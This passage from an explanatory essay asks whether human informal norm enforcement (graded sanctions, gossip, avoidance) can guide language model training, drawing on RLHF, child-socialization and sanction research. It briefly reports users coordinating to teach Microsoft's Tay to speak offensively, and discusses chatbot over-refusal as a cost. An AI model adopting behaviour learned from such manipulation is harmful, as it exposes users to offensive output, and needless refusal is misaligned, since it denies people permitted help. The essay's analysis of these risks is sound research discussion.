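# Whether informal norm enforcement among people offers a template for shaping language model behavior

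## What do people do when someone says the wrong thing, and why apply it to language models?

Informal norm enforcement is how people steer one another's conduct without police, courts or a rulebook. They frown, tease, fall silent, take someone aside, complain to a third person or stop inviting the offender. Much of this concerns speech. Several researchers have proposed that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could learn what is appropriate to say in a similar way.

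Suppose a new employee asks in a work chat where the team keeps last quarter's figures, and a colleague types "that's a dumb question". Nobody might react, which could mean that the others find the remark acceptable, that they dislike it but don't want to get involved, or that they haven't seen it. The chat might go quiet until someone answers the question with unusual courtesy. A teammate might make a joke of it ("we save the clever ones for you"), which shows the colleague that the remark was unwelcome without confronting him. The manager might send him a private message. Two people might gossip about it over lunch, and he may never find out, but both of them will be a little more careful about what they type. If he keeps making such remarks, people may stop adding him to new projects, probably without telling him why.

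If someone used the same four words in a chat among close friends, in reply to one who had asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich, the likely response would be laughter or a worse insult. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes how two friends can develop a bantering style in which both automatically hear insults as play, even where wider norms would condemn the words. A friend who solemnly objected would get odd looks, rather than the one who made the remark. But even among friends, the remark is not always acceptable. The same group might well fall silent if the person asking the question had just failed an exam for the second time.

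### Norms and sanctions

A social norm is a shared expectation about behavior in a kind of situation, upheld by other people's reactions. A speech norm is a social norm about what people say, how, to whom and in what setting. A sanction is any reaction by others that encourages or discourages a behavior. This includes praise, but "sanction" without a qualifier means disapproval here. Sanctions are graded when their strength varies with the seriousness of the breach or with how often the person has committed it. The reactions in the work chat range from mild to severe, but whether people start with the mild ones and work up is an empirical question.

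Leibo and colleagues use "norm" more narrowly, for standards that hold among strangers across a large group. They treat what is appropriate between friends separately because it depends on the history of the friendship. The wider usage suits speech better because so much speech is between people who know each other. But the distinction matters for the comparison with machines because a chatbot and its user usually meet as strangers.

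What people usually do can differ from what they approve of. Half an office may grumble about clients in the team chat while most of them think it unprofessional, and a newcomer who only counted messages would wrongly conclude that they approve. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that a society's norms may differ from observed behavior and still appear in its members' shared beliefs. People's reactions help an observer tell practice from approval, but they are an imperfect guide. When everyone grumbles, nobody is in a good position to object, so the disapproval stays hidden.

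Informal sanctions also differ from law and written rules. When a personnel department warns someone for breaking the company's ban on insults, it relies on an office, a written code and a procedure. The teammate with the joke needs none of these. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell count mocking, criticism, exclusion from cooperation and ostracism as punishment, alongside physical injury and material loss, and note that for most of history people lived without any central body to enforce rules. They add that even formal enforcement depends on voluntary cooperation. A law has little effect if the police will not make arrests, judges will not rule and voters do not object.

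### Five regularities

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a later paper on human behavior, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues set out to explain five regularities: norms depend on context, they are largely arbitrary, people follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and sanctions maintain them. The list summarizes earlier research in psychology and the social sciences.

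Whether behavior is acceptable depends on the place, the person's identity and role, and the culture. Loud speech is welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema. A man may mock his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped. A smile at a stranger comes across as warm in one society and as rude or flirtatious in another.

Norms are arbitrary in the sense that a society could have settled on different ones. People might have greeted each other without shaking hands, or worn a color other than black to funerals. This does not make norms trivial. The 2024 paper describes a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which dissenters accepted persecution rather than conform. Slurs are a plainer example. A word can be a slur even if its literal meaning is innocent, so a newcomer could not work out from first principles which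 words are slurs.

People follow norms automatically, and this is perhaps the regularity they notice least in themselves. Leibo and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Railton in which two colleagues, Martha and Rick, chat while hurrying across campus to class. Rick is coming up for promotion, and Martha is much more senior. The promotion is on both their minds, but it would not occur to either of them to mention it. They are following a speech norm even though neither sanctions the other. People are also poor at stating the norms they follow. Most can tell when someone is standing too close in conversation, but few could give the rule. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit, and call those that people can put into words, such as proverbs and laws, explicit.

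Some norms, including harmful ones, last for generations, while others shift within a few years. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and others in which a minority that kept to its own convention converted the whole group once it exceeded roughly a quarter of the members. Governments can also change norms. American states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers could show that legalization itself changed attitudes.

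Finally, sanctions affect bystanders as well as offenders. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers and may vote accordingly, even though the remark does not punish the prime minister, who will never hear it.

Unlike the rest of the list, sanctioning is linked to norms by definition in Leibo and colleagues' theory, as they acknowledge. They define normative behavior as behavior that a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages. This is a reasonable way to set up a theory, but the definition is not evidence that people come to know norms mainly through sanctions. Someone would want such evidence before copying the process in a machine.

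### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) is. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. At each point the model predicts the next word, and an algorithm then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the word that actually came next a little more likely. Developers don't explicitly teach the model manners at this stage, but the novels, forums and advice columns in the training text are full of people being rude and others reacting, and the model learns much of this. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a cleaning robot. In 2016, safety researchers considered it hard to specify that such a robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. A language model has already learned that a phone is more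 likely than a wrapper to belong to someone.

A model at this stage has no settled way of speaking. Given the opening of the work chat, it might continue with a kind answer or with insults, since both occur in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of how an assistant should respond.

Next, raters look at two replies to the same request and choose the better one. This choice, called a preference comparison, does not record how much better the winner was. Developers use a large number of these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score called the reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judgments need not come from people. In constitutional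 AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a model judges the replies against written principles. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the answer directly.

Raters differ somewhat from the colleagues in the work chat. Leibo and colleagues compare them to a jury, because a company can instruct raters to apply its rubric and set aside their own tastes. The reward may then reflect a decision about how a product should sound rather than anyone's spontaneous disapproval. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield objects more fundamentally that the procedure assumes people already have preferences that developers need only extract. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield argues that groups form their members' judgments through shared institutions and conversation, even conversations about whether it was all right for a coworker to leave the milk out.

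All the training described so far changes the model's weights, which then normally stay fixed while people use it. A model can also learn within a conversation, without any change to its weights. If a user writes "no jokes, please", that sentence becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next reply, and the jokes will probably stop. They may return in a new conversation, unless the product has saved a note of the request.

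Leibo and colleagues liken the weights to slowly formed long-term memory and the text of the conversation to the brain's fast memory for recent episodes. They say implicit norms are stored in the weights, while newly learned explicit norms work through the context. They also consider training the weights a much more robust way to get a behavior than asking for it in a prompt. A human sanction seems to work in both ways. The colleague who meets with silence softens his next message, and after enough silences he no longer thinks of typing such things. Anyone who wants to use sanctions on a model has to decide which effect to aim for, because the two require different engineering.

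### The template and its supporters

The proposal, "the template" for short, is that developers should shape models as people shape one another, through graded sanctions that depend on context. Leibo and colleagues come closest to stating it in full in their 2024 paper. They regard sanctioning as a kind of universal interface, which people already use to show each other what is appropriate and could also use on machines. Each community or app developer would take a copy of a general model and keep adjusting it based on its own users' reactions.

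Leibo and colleagues consider giving those users "sanction now" buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval. They think this would miss nuance and be inflexible, since some communities use dislike buttons and others express displeasure in words. They would rather have software detect the sanctions people already give. A network that has learned to predict emojis can represent the emotional tone of a message in some detail, and a user who breaks off or restarts a conversation also gives a hint. Developers could combine such signals into a reward. Leibo and colleagues think the model should also learn from watching people sanction each other, for instance from a forum's records of what got members banned.

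Much of Leibo and colleagues' argument is about context. A user knows who she is, why she is asking and who else is reading, but the chatbot has only the text it is given. Developers compensate by making it bland, like a corporate helpline. No single standard suits both a comedy-writing assistant, which should be able to swear, and an assistant for kindergarten teachers, which should not. The paper also cites research on drag queens' posts, which automated systems often score as highly toxic because of words the community uses playfully. Leibo and colleagues explicitly give as much weight to over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) as to offensive output.

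The regularities in human norms lend some support to having models learn from people's reactions. If norms are arbitrary, a model cannot deduce them, and if people follow many of them without being able to state them, developers cannot write them all down. Any list would also go out of date, whereas people keep reacting for as long as they care about the norm. But anyone can react. In 2016 a group of users coordinated to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had no way of assessing whom to trust, to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing and a delay before newly learned norms take effect. That seems sensible, although a long delay would give up some of the quick adaptation that makes live reactions attractive.

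Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion from the theory of contracts. No contract covers every situation, and people fill the gaps with norms and laws outside the document. Instructions to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, will have the same gaps. In one of their examples, an agent is choosing suppliers for a large retailer, and a prospective supplier's salesperson sends emails with negative statements about a racial group or a political party. Should the agent take its business elsewhere? They can imagine one community that would want the agent to react to the racial remarks and ignore the political ones, another that would consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to commerce, and a third that would reject any supplier whose staff made personal attacks.

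They argue that such an agent needs normative competence, which is the ability to detect sanctions, tell which behavior caused them, and adjust. A stock of norms learned in advance would not be enough. Hadfield gives the example of an image generator that has learned that it is bad to draw only white men and applies this to German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have known better, or would have asked whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* casts actors of color as America's founders. She thinks people can work out the norms of any community they find themselves in, and that this general ability is the thing to reproduce.

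The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had made a more modest case in 2019. He argued that learning everything people value is very hard, but that avoiding catastrophe may only require a system to learn what not to do. Children learn much of this, including not to litter, not to take other people's things, and what not to say in public. Shah took this as proof that the problem has a solution. He also thought it easier to check whether a system follows familiar norms than whether it has grasped human values. But he had doubts. For example, powerful AI might change the world faster than norms usually change, and it isn't obvious how to turn "follow the norms" into a quantity for an algorithm to maximize.

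None of these authors defends the whole template. Shah wanted systems to infer norms from many kinds of evidence, including the state of a room, where an unbroken vase suggests that one should not knock vases over. Sanctions had no special place in his argument. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell do make sanctions central, but they want agents to read the social situation when they act, with help from institutions that classify behavior. They doubt that training alone could supply the answers beforehand. The 2024 paper proposes using sanctions as reward in training, yet in 2026 Leibo and colleagues maintain that a human sanction is social information, fundamentally different from the reward in reinforcement learning. The objection to grading with the button is an argument about nuance, and no experiment supports it.

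It is therefore best to take the template apart into three claims, since the evidence could favor one and count against another.

- On reward design, the claim is that a training reward can do for a model what a sanction does for a person. It is in trouble if sanctions work mainly by telling people something that a single number leaves out.
- On the granularity of feedback, the claim is that reactions of varying strength teach a model more than a bare choice between two replies. This presupposes that people do grade their sanctions, and that the grades survive the conversion into a training signal.
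- On context, the claim is that a model can learn from reactions which norm applies in which setting, so that it would treat "that's a dumb question" as banter among friends and as an insult in the work chat. The main alternative is a fixed rule for all settings, which will misfire among the friends but is much easier to state and to check.

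## Do people learn speech norms mainly by being sanctioned?

A person could learn a speech norm in at least four ways. Someone might react badly when she breaks it, she might watch what other people say and how others respond, someone might tell her the rule, or she might work it out from a few cases. The template assumes that people learn mainly in the first way. The last way overlaps with the others, since she has to infer the rule from reactions, observation or instruction. But it also raises the question of whether a reaction simply strengthens or weakens a habit, or whether she treats it as evidence about a rule.

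Early childhood is a good place to look, because parents correct their children's speech openly and often.

### How parents teach politeness

For *What's the Magic Word*, Gleason, Perlmann and Greif (1984) recorded dinner in eight middle-class Boston homes, each with a child of three or four, with no researcher in the room. The 199 minutes of tape contain 53 exchanges involving formulas such as "please" and "thank you", or one every 3.75 minutes. The children used such formulas 36 times, 21 of them (58%) after a parent had asked for the formula or supplied it, and only eight spontaneously. The other seven were pleas, typically whined, after a parent had said no.

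In one exchange, a girl announced that she wanted more milk, and her mother asked whether that was the way to ask. The girl tried "please", then "please gimme milk", which her mother rejected. Eventually her mother said the whole sentence, "Please, may I have more milk?", and the girl repeated it. Holding back the milk was a real sanction for a small child, but she could tell from it only that something was wrong with her request, not what was wrong. She didn't find the right form until her mother said it.

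She could not easily have found it by copying her parents either. Gleason and colleagues point out that parents gave orders with "please" tacked on, such as "eat your egg, please", but did not accept the same form from their children. Only children need the phrase "May I be excused?", since an adult who wants to leave the table says "excuse me" and goes. The best argument for correction in the dinner recordings seems to be that some speech norms depend on who is speaking, and the people a child watches most have a different role from hers.

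In an earlier laboratory study, *Hi, Thanks, and Goodbye*, Greif and Gleason (1980) invited 22 children aged two to five to a playroom twice, once with each parent. At the end of each visit, an assistant brought in a gift and followed the same script, pausing to let the child say hello, thank you and goodbye. The children said thank you without prompting on 7% of visits. When they didn't, the parent prompted them about half the time, and 86% of those prompts worked. When one boy refused, his father kept insisting and finally told him that this was "not nice".

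The parents themselves thanked the assistant on only 15 of the 44 visits, so the children heard about thanking people more often than they saw it done.

The 86% figure measures obedience rather than learning. Nearly all the prompts contained the word "say", and the children repeated exactly what came after it. One two-year-old thanked the assistant for her toy by speaking to the door after the assistant had left. If prompting quickly built a habit, the older children should have needed less of it, but Greif and Gleason saw no tendency for them to produce more of the formulas on their own, though with 22 children they could have missed a modest one. It is also debatable whether "say thank you" is a sanction, since it implies a complaint but is mostly an instruction.

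Asking a child "What do you say?" is closer to a mild sanction than to instruction, since the child has to find the words. Becker (1988), in *The Success of Parents' Indirect Techniques for Teaching their Preschoolers Pragmatic Skills*, followed five preschoolers and found that they corrected themselves after 59% of their parents' 174 indirect comments. A child was visibly puzzled only once and made the wrong correction only three times. But a hint works only if the child already knows the answer. Becker suggests that parents may turn to hints once their children are fairly skilled, in which case the hints would keep a norm in use rather than teach it.

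In *Pragmatic Socialization* (Becker, 1994), five families taped themselves over a year. Parents commented on 15 kinds of behavior, usually indirectly and mostly when children made an error or left something out. Becker proposes that indirect comments help because they force children to produce the right words themselves. That is plausible, but a record of what parents say cannot confirm it.

None of these studies includes children whose parents never intervened in how they spoke, and such children would be hard to find. Gleason and colleagues note that every family they had seen intervened in some way, so nobody can say whether children would become polite as early without intervention. The recordings show that correction is common, at least among middle-class American families, but not that children learn politeness from it.

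Parents also seem to correct some things much more than others. Gleason, Snow and colleagues (1990), in *Developmental perspectives on politeness*, studied how children in 110 families learn when politeness is called for, which depends on how well the speakers know each other, who has more power and how much the speaker is asking for. Children got plenty of information about this from talking with their parents, but seldom direct instruction. Parents drill the polite phrases, but children largely have to work out for themselves that asking a stranger for a big favor calls for more politeness than asking a sister for a small one. This is a problem for the template, because sensitivity to context is what its supporters most want a model to learn.

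There is also evidence against the simplest account of reward, in which children learn to say "please" because it gets them what they want. Ervin-Tripp, Lampert and Guo (1990), in *Politeness and persuasion in children's control acts*, studied how children aged two to eleven try to get others to do things. They found that adults refused young children's polite requests more often than their other requests, and concluded that children could not have learned politeness from its success. But by age five the children were more polite when they were asking for more, so adults may have refused because of the size of the request. The finding also doesn't rule out learning from praise, since a parent can praise a child for asking politely and still refuse the request.

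How children learn which words are taboo is poorly understood. Sanctions may matter more here than in learning what to say, since parents do punish swearing. Some psychologists think this punishment gives taboo words their emotional charge, much as an animal comes to fear a sound that precedes a shock. But the child can also learn from a scolding which word is taboo, as can any siblings who overhear it.

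### Learning by watching

Very young children learn from how people react to others. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds saw an adult do something with an object, such as pulling a toy dumbbell apart, while a second adult reacted either angrily or neutrally. The infants were less likely to copy the action after an angry reaction, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing. They had learned from a sanction aimed at someone else, but it is less clear that they had learned a norm, because they may just have been wary of the angry adult.

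Even infants seem to expect certain sanctions. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen in surprise. The infants showed surprise when a group disapproved of and excluded an individual who had behaved like everyone else, and also when a group welcomed one who had behaved differently. If infants already connect fitting in with approval, then a learner who sees what everyone does can predict who will be sanctioned without being sanctioned herself. A pupil response is weak evidence for understanding a norm, but it suggests that infants make this connection before they are old enough to be taught polite speech.

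In their own experiment, Turner and colleagues tested whether three-year-olds are guided by what a group does or by how it reacts. The children watched videos in which four adults, one after another, got a toy out of a box by a slow method that included inefficient steps. A fifth adult then used a quicker method, and the four either smiled and praised her, frowned and told her that this was not how to do it, or did not react. Each child then tried three boxes. The children usually began with the slow method, even after seeing the group praise the quick one. They did so on an average of 2.91 of the three boxes after seeing praise, 2.81 after seeing condemnation and 2.45 after seeing no reaction, and the differences were not statistically significant.

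This result is striking but easy to overstate. Each group had only 11 children, and nearly all of them copied the majority anyway, which left little room for disapproval of the quick method to have an effect. Praise for the fifth adult didn't make the other method wrong, so children who stuck with it weren't defying anyone. The adults were also strangers on a screen who never reacted to the child, and Turner and colleagues accept that a parent's reactions, or reactions to the child's own behavior, might matter more. Finally, the task was opening boxes, so the result may not apply to speech.

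Children copy much of what they see, but not everything. In another experiment that Turner and colleagues describe, Horner and Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, with some useless steps included. When the box was transparent, making the useless steps obvious, the chimpanzees dropped them and the children kept them. Yet in a different experiment, children aged four to six did not go along with a majority that performed a useless step. This seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' result, though the difference in age or task may explain it.

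How exactly children copy an action also seems to depend on what they think it is for. Turner and colleagues cite work by Herrmann and others in which children copied more exactly when the experimenter presented the action as a convention, or when they saw two adults perform it in unison. Perhaps children keep the useless steps when they think they are looking at a custom. Most speech norms would be customs in this sense. The mechanics of pouring milk don't explain why "may I have" is better than "gimme", so a child who wants to fit in has little choice but to copy the whole phrase.

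### Rules, stated and inferred

Telling a child the norm can be enough to change the child's behavior. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose some items and then heard someone endorse different ones, either as the conventional choice or as a personal preference. The children gave up their own choices more often when the speaker cited a convention rather than a preference. This was true even when the speaker was another child, so the children were not merely deferring to adults.

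Nobody in this experiment disapproved of anything. However, the experiment cannot rule out that a statement about what people do at tea parties hints at disapproval of anyone who does otherwise, and that a child who has sat through hundreds of dinners with her parents picks up the hint. Stated rules also cannot fully explain how people learn norms, because people cannot put many of their norms into words.

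Children infer norms that nobody has stated. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* reports that they think there is a right and a wrong way to do a new action even if no adult has said anything like "this is the way it goes". In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), three-year-olds inferred a norm even when an adult had given no sign of one in words or behavior, and they objected when someone else broke it. Being sanctioned cannot have taught them that norm, because they had made it up themselves.

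A child who objects to an action may be pointing out a mistake ("that's not how it works") rather than an offense against a shared expectation. But even if she does see it as an offense, a learner who infers a rule from a single action will end up believing in many rules that nobody else holds, and she needs some way to discard them. Other people's reactions could help. If her cousin does the same thing differently and nobody minds, there probably isn't a rule. Sanctions, and their absence, would then matter less for acquiring norms than for discarding false ones. This guess fits the experiments, but none of them tests it.

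Learning a rule from a handful of cases can be rational. Suppose a new shop assistant has seen the manager rebuke colleagues for swearing five times, always with customers nearby. She wonders whether the rule is "no swearing at work" or "no swearing in front of customers". If the broader rule were in force, and half the swearing the manager heard took place in the stockroom, away from customers, the probability that all five rebukes would happen in front of customers is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Under the narrower rule, that probability is 1. If she initially thought the two rules equally likely, she should now favor the narrower one by 32 to 1, according to Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. After only two such rebukes, the odds would have been 4 to 1.

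Nobody has told the assistant the rule or rebuked her. But the calculation depends on what the manager hears. If he never goes into the stockroom, she can't learn from the five rebukes what is acceptable there. She must also have thought of the right rule as a possibility. And the fact that she could reason this way doesn't show that people do.

The assistant's evidence consists entirely of sanctions, so sanctions can matter a great deal even if people infer rules. The idea that people infer rules does conflict with the narrower view that sanctions work by making the sanctioned behavior more or less likely to recur.

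*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends a version of the view that people learn norms mainly by being sanctioned. Learning from the natural consequences of one's actions can be slow or fatal. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom may die before learning to avoid it, and a farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame his technique, the seed, the soil or the weather. A scolding does less harm, and it can come while the learner is still making the mistake. People care about being scolded because they learned as babies to associate a caregiver's good mood with food, warmth and gentle touch, and a bad mood with loud and unpleasant noises, until they valued approval in itself. On this account, people don't need a special inborn capacity for norms, but they do need teachers whose interests are roughly in line with their own, as a father's are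 when he teaches his child to farm.

The paper presents this as an account of how norms could have begun, and it contains no new data. Its explanation of why disapproval hurts is believable, but it explains less well how the learner knows what the disapproval is about. Fast feedback helps, but the girl who wanted milk got hers at once and was still stuck. The paper also counts any regularity in behavior as a norm, which makes norms easier to explain. Reinforcement could well teach a child to say "please" before every request, but it is harder to see how reinforcement alone would lead a three-year-old to tell someone off for breaking a rule that no one has ever enforced against her.

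Leibo and colleagues' 2026 theory explains behavior without reward. They propose that a person acts by completing a familiar pattern, in effect asking what someone like her does in a situation like this. They accept that incentives affect people but think pattern completion can account for those effects too. If they are right, people learn norms mainly by watching, reading and listening. However, their theory starts with an adult who already has a culture, and they acknowledge that it explains less about how a child acquires one. It therefore can't settle whether people learn norms mainly by being sanctioned.

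### How much of the premise stands

Adults get much less open correction than children. The parents in the dinner recordings never prompted each other, and a new employee who writes a curt email will rarely be told to say please. She has to rely on subtler reactions, or on seeing how other people write. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) cites earlier experiments suggesting that adults quickly infer the norms of a new environment and adjust to them, and finds that children do so too after only brief exposure. These studies deal with how generously or selfishly people treat each other, so applying them to speech is an extrapolation.

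Turner and colleagues note that in research on adults, beliefs about what others approve of tend to predict people's intentions better than beliefs about what others do. They found the reverse in three-year-olds, but they caution that some of the adult research relied on self-reports, whereas they measured behavior. In any case, a person can form a belief about what others approve of without anyone having disapproved of her.

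The claim that people learn speech norms mainly by being sanctioned is too strong. People can pick up a norm without being sanctioned, and by age three a single demonstration or a remark from another child can be enough. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that reactions are an important part of the evidence people learn from, whether those reactions are aimed at them or at someone else. Being corrected directly probably matters most when the learner has nobody suitable to copy, as with "may I be excused?", or has guessed the wrong rule. How much each of the four routes contributes is unknown, because none of these studies compares them all on the same norm.

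A developer who relied on sanctions alone would therefore copy only part of what people do. The mother at the dinner table rejected two requests and then supplied the sentence she wanted. Developers already do something similar when they train a model on example answers before scoring its own answers, and nothing in the evidence on children suggests that scores could replace the examples.

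## Are human sanctions graded, and does grading them help?

If people learn partly from one another's reactions, they could judge how badly they have erred by how strong the reaction is. They might get a raised eyebrow for a slip and a week of silence for a serious offense. Any lesson the template offers about how finely to grade feedback depends on people grading their reactions this way.

People could grade sanctions by the seriousness of the offense, responding more harshly to a cruel joke than to a tactless one, or by repetition, groaning at a joke the first time and reprimanding the teller the fifth. They could also vary the kind of sanction, confronting one offender, gossiping about another and avoiding a third. This variation alone doesn't create a scale from mild to severe, since it isn't obvious whether being told off is worse than being talked about. A group could do one of these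 things and not the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Do people escalate when someone repeats an offense?

In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) examined 308 conversations from her field notes of 1974 and 1996–97. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari lived mainly by foraging in the 1970s and had settled in permanent villages by the 1990s. They punished one another mostly by talking. In 171 of the conversations (56%) someone criticized a person for breaking a norm, while only 22 included praise. People who complained harshly were also unlikely to share food with the target until their anger had passed.

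Of the 171 cases, 22% consisted of mocking, joking or pantomime, 41% of outright criticism or complaint, and 35% of harsh criticism. The other 2% combined criticism with violence. These figures alone don't show escalation, since the mild and harsh cases could have involved different people or offenses, but Wiessner also followed what happened afterwards. Mockery was often the first step, especially against "big-shot" behavior, and everyone understood that worse would follow if the target ignored it. People teased two men who kept showing off, and when neither changed, the teasing turned into harsh criticism over the following days. One man left for a few weeks after others refused to share meat with him, and the other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared it widely.

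Sanctions did not always start mild and escalate. Inappropriate sexual relations drew heated criticism from the start. People seldom criticized the habitually lazy or stingy, who instead had low standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. Wiessner doesn't count how often mockery led to something harsher, and several of the recorded conversations could be about the same offense. Her account is good evidence that escalation happens in a small community whose members know each other's histories, but weaker evidence of how regularly it happens.

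In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed eight features of institutions that had successfully managed shared resources over long periods. The fifth is graduated sanctions, which rise with the number or seriousness of a person's offenses. Game theorists had supposed that users of a commons would need to threaten total retaliation, with everyone overusing the resource as soon as one person did. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues explain in *Taking sanctioning seriously* (2021) that Ostrom valued graduated penalties more for beginning with forgiveness than for punishing.

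Ostrom called the list speculative, and most evidence on how such rules develop covers no more than a few decades. De Moor and colleagues went further back, coding the surviving rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Some match the principle closely. In 1621 the Dutch commons of Exel fined people who kept too many sheep six stuivers per sheep for a first offense and twice that for a second, with a further penalty for a third. An 1806 rule from Raalterwoold set fines for stray herds by size, from two gulden for up to 25 animals to just over five for more than 60. It also fined people for taking manure, at two gulden for the first offense, six for the second and twelve for the third.

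Such rules were rare, however. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish and zero in the English. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any sanction. Penalties that varied with the circumstances or the offender's status were more common in the Spanish commons, at 27%. A fine might depend, for example, on whether the offense took place by day or night. Such penalties are closer to the template's idea of context-dependent sanctions than to a ladder of rising penalties.

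All these commons lasted a long time, so a commons can evidently survive without written graduated penalties. But the sample has no short-lived commons for comparison, so it doesn't show that the penalties are useless. Also, only formal sanctions left a record. Neighbors may have teased and scolded a man with too many sheep for years before anyone fined him. People enforce speech norms almost entirely by informal means, so for those norms Ostrom's principle offers an analogy and a reason to be forgiving at first, but not much evidence.

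### Do worse breaches bring stronger sanctions?

People in very different societies think sanctions should be graded. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) presented 22,863 people in 57 countries with ten scenarios, such as someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate the behavior was, then rated four responses to it: making an angry remark, telling someone else, avoiding the person in future and doing nothing.

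Within almost every country, the worse people thought the behavior was, the more appropriate they found each sanction. The average correlation between the appropriateness of the behavior and that of the response was −0.77 for an angry remark, −0.67 for gossip, −0.39 for avoidance and 0.57 for doing nothing. The data came from convenience samples of students and others, which don't represent whole populations, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

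Doing nothing also had the highest average rating of the four responses, at 2.67 on a scale from 0 to 5, followed by the angry remark at 2.61, gossip at 2.40 and avoidance at 2.02. Doing nothing was rated highest in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26. Most of the breaches were minor, and people evidently think it proper to let many minor breaches pass, so a learner who took silence for approval would often be wrong.

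In the laboratory, people also act on the belief that worse breaches deserve more punishment. In one standard experiment, players contribute money to a common pot and can then pay to reduce the earnings of those who gave too little. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, calculated from two such experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that players spent 2.25 to 3 times as much punishing large shortfalls as small ones. In *Neural architecture of social punishment*, which used a queue-jumping scenario, participants were more willing to punish when the offense affected more people in the queue.

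Balafoutas and colleagues then looked for the same pattern at the two largest train stations in Cologne. In full view of a passenger standing alone, an actor threw either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag containing the cup and other things onto the platform. An assistant nearby noted what the passenger did. Thirty of the 202 passengers who saw the cup reprimanded the actor or asked her to pick it up, as did 29 of the 202 who saw the bag. The reprimands were not noticeably harsher for the bag either. Yet other passengers surveyed at the stations thought that littering with the bag was worse and, on the whole, that it deserved the stronger reprimand.

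In half of the trials, the actor dropped some books a few seconds after littering, which gave the passenger a chance to punish her by not helping. About 13% helped when she had thrown a coffee cup and 12% when she had thrown a bag of trash. In an earlier experiment at the same location in which the actor had not littered, 43% helped. Littering therefore made passengers much less likely to help, but whether she had thrown a cup or a bag made little difference.

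The researchers chose enough passengers to almost certainly detect a difference as large as the one in the laboratory, but they could have missed a smaller one. By the usual calculation, the true difference in reprimand rates could be as large as about seven percentage points in either direction. Both offenses were also littering among strangers, so the result doesn't show that people react to a slur as they would to a clumsy compliment. It does count against the assumption that people automatically match their reactions to the severity of the offense.

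Fear is one explanation for the reprimands. Among surveyed passengers who said the littering would bother them but that they wouldn't punish it, 54% of those asked about the cup and 67% of those asked about the bag said they feared retaliation. Someone who dumps a whole bag of trash in front of a stranger may seem more likely to retaliate when challenged. If a larger offense increases both the wish to punish and the risk of doing so, the two effects can cancel out. In most laboratory games, by contrast, punishing a large offense costs no more per unit of punishment than punishing a small one.

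Fear of retaliation doesn't explain why passengers withheld help equally from both litterers, since nobody in the survey said they would help a litterer to avoid it. People here seem to have followed a simple rule. Some were put off helping by as little as a coffee cup, and others thought one should help regardless. Among respondents who would refuse to help at least one of the litterers, 90% would refuse both. Among those who would help at least one, 97% were equally likely to help either.

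### Confrontation, gossip and avoidance

People also choose between kinds of sanction. For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch adults every evening for two weeks about behavior they considered wrong. Participants had told someone else about the offense in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided them in 35%. When participants had been present for the offense, they confronted the offender about as often as they gossiped (43% and 46%).

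The more wrong participants thought the behavior was, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and the less likely they were to confront them. The evidence for the drop in confrontation is weaker than for the other two effects. But with worse offenses, participants felt a stronger urge to punish in every way that Molho and colleagues asked about, including confrontational ways such as shouting at the offender.

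Participants also confronted offenders more when they had power over them, and gossiped about and avoided them more when they had less power. This fits the work chat, where the manager can send a private message and a junior colleague may prefer to complain over lunch. Participants were also more likely to confront people they valued, which Molho and colleagues measured by asking how much money participants would give up so that the offender could receive €10. They confronted offenders far more when they were the victim than when someone else was.

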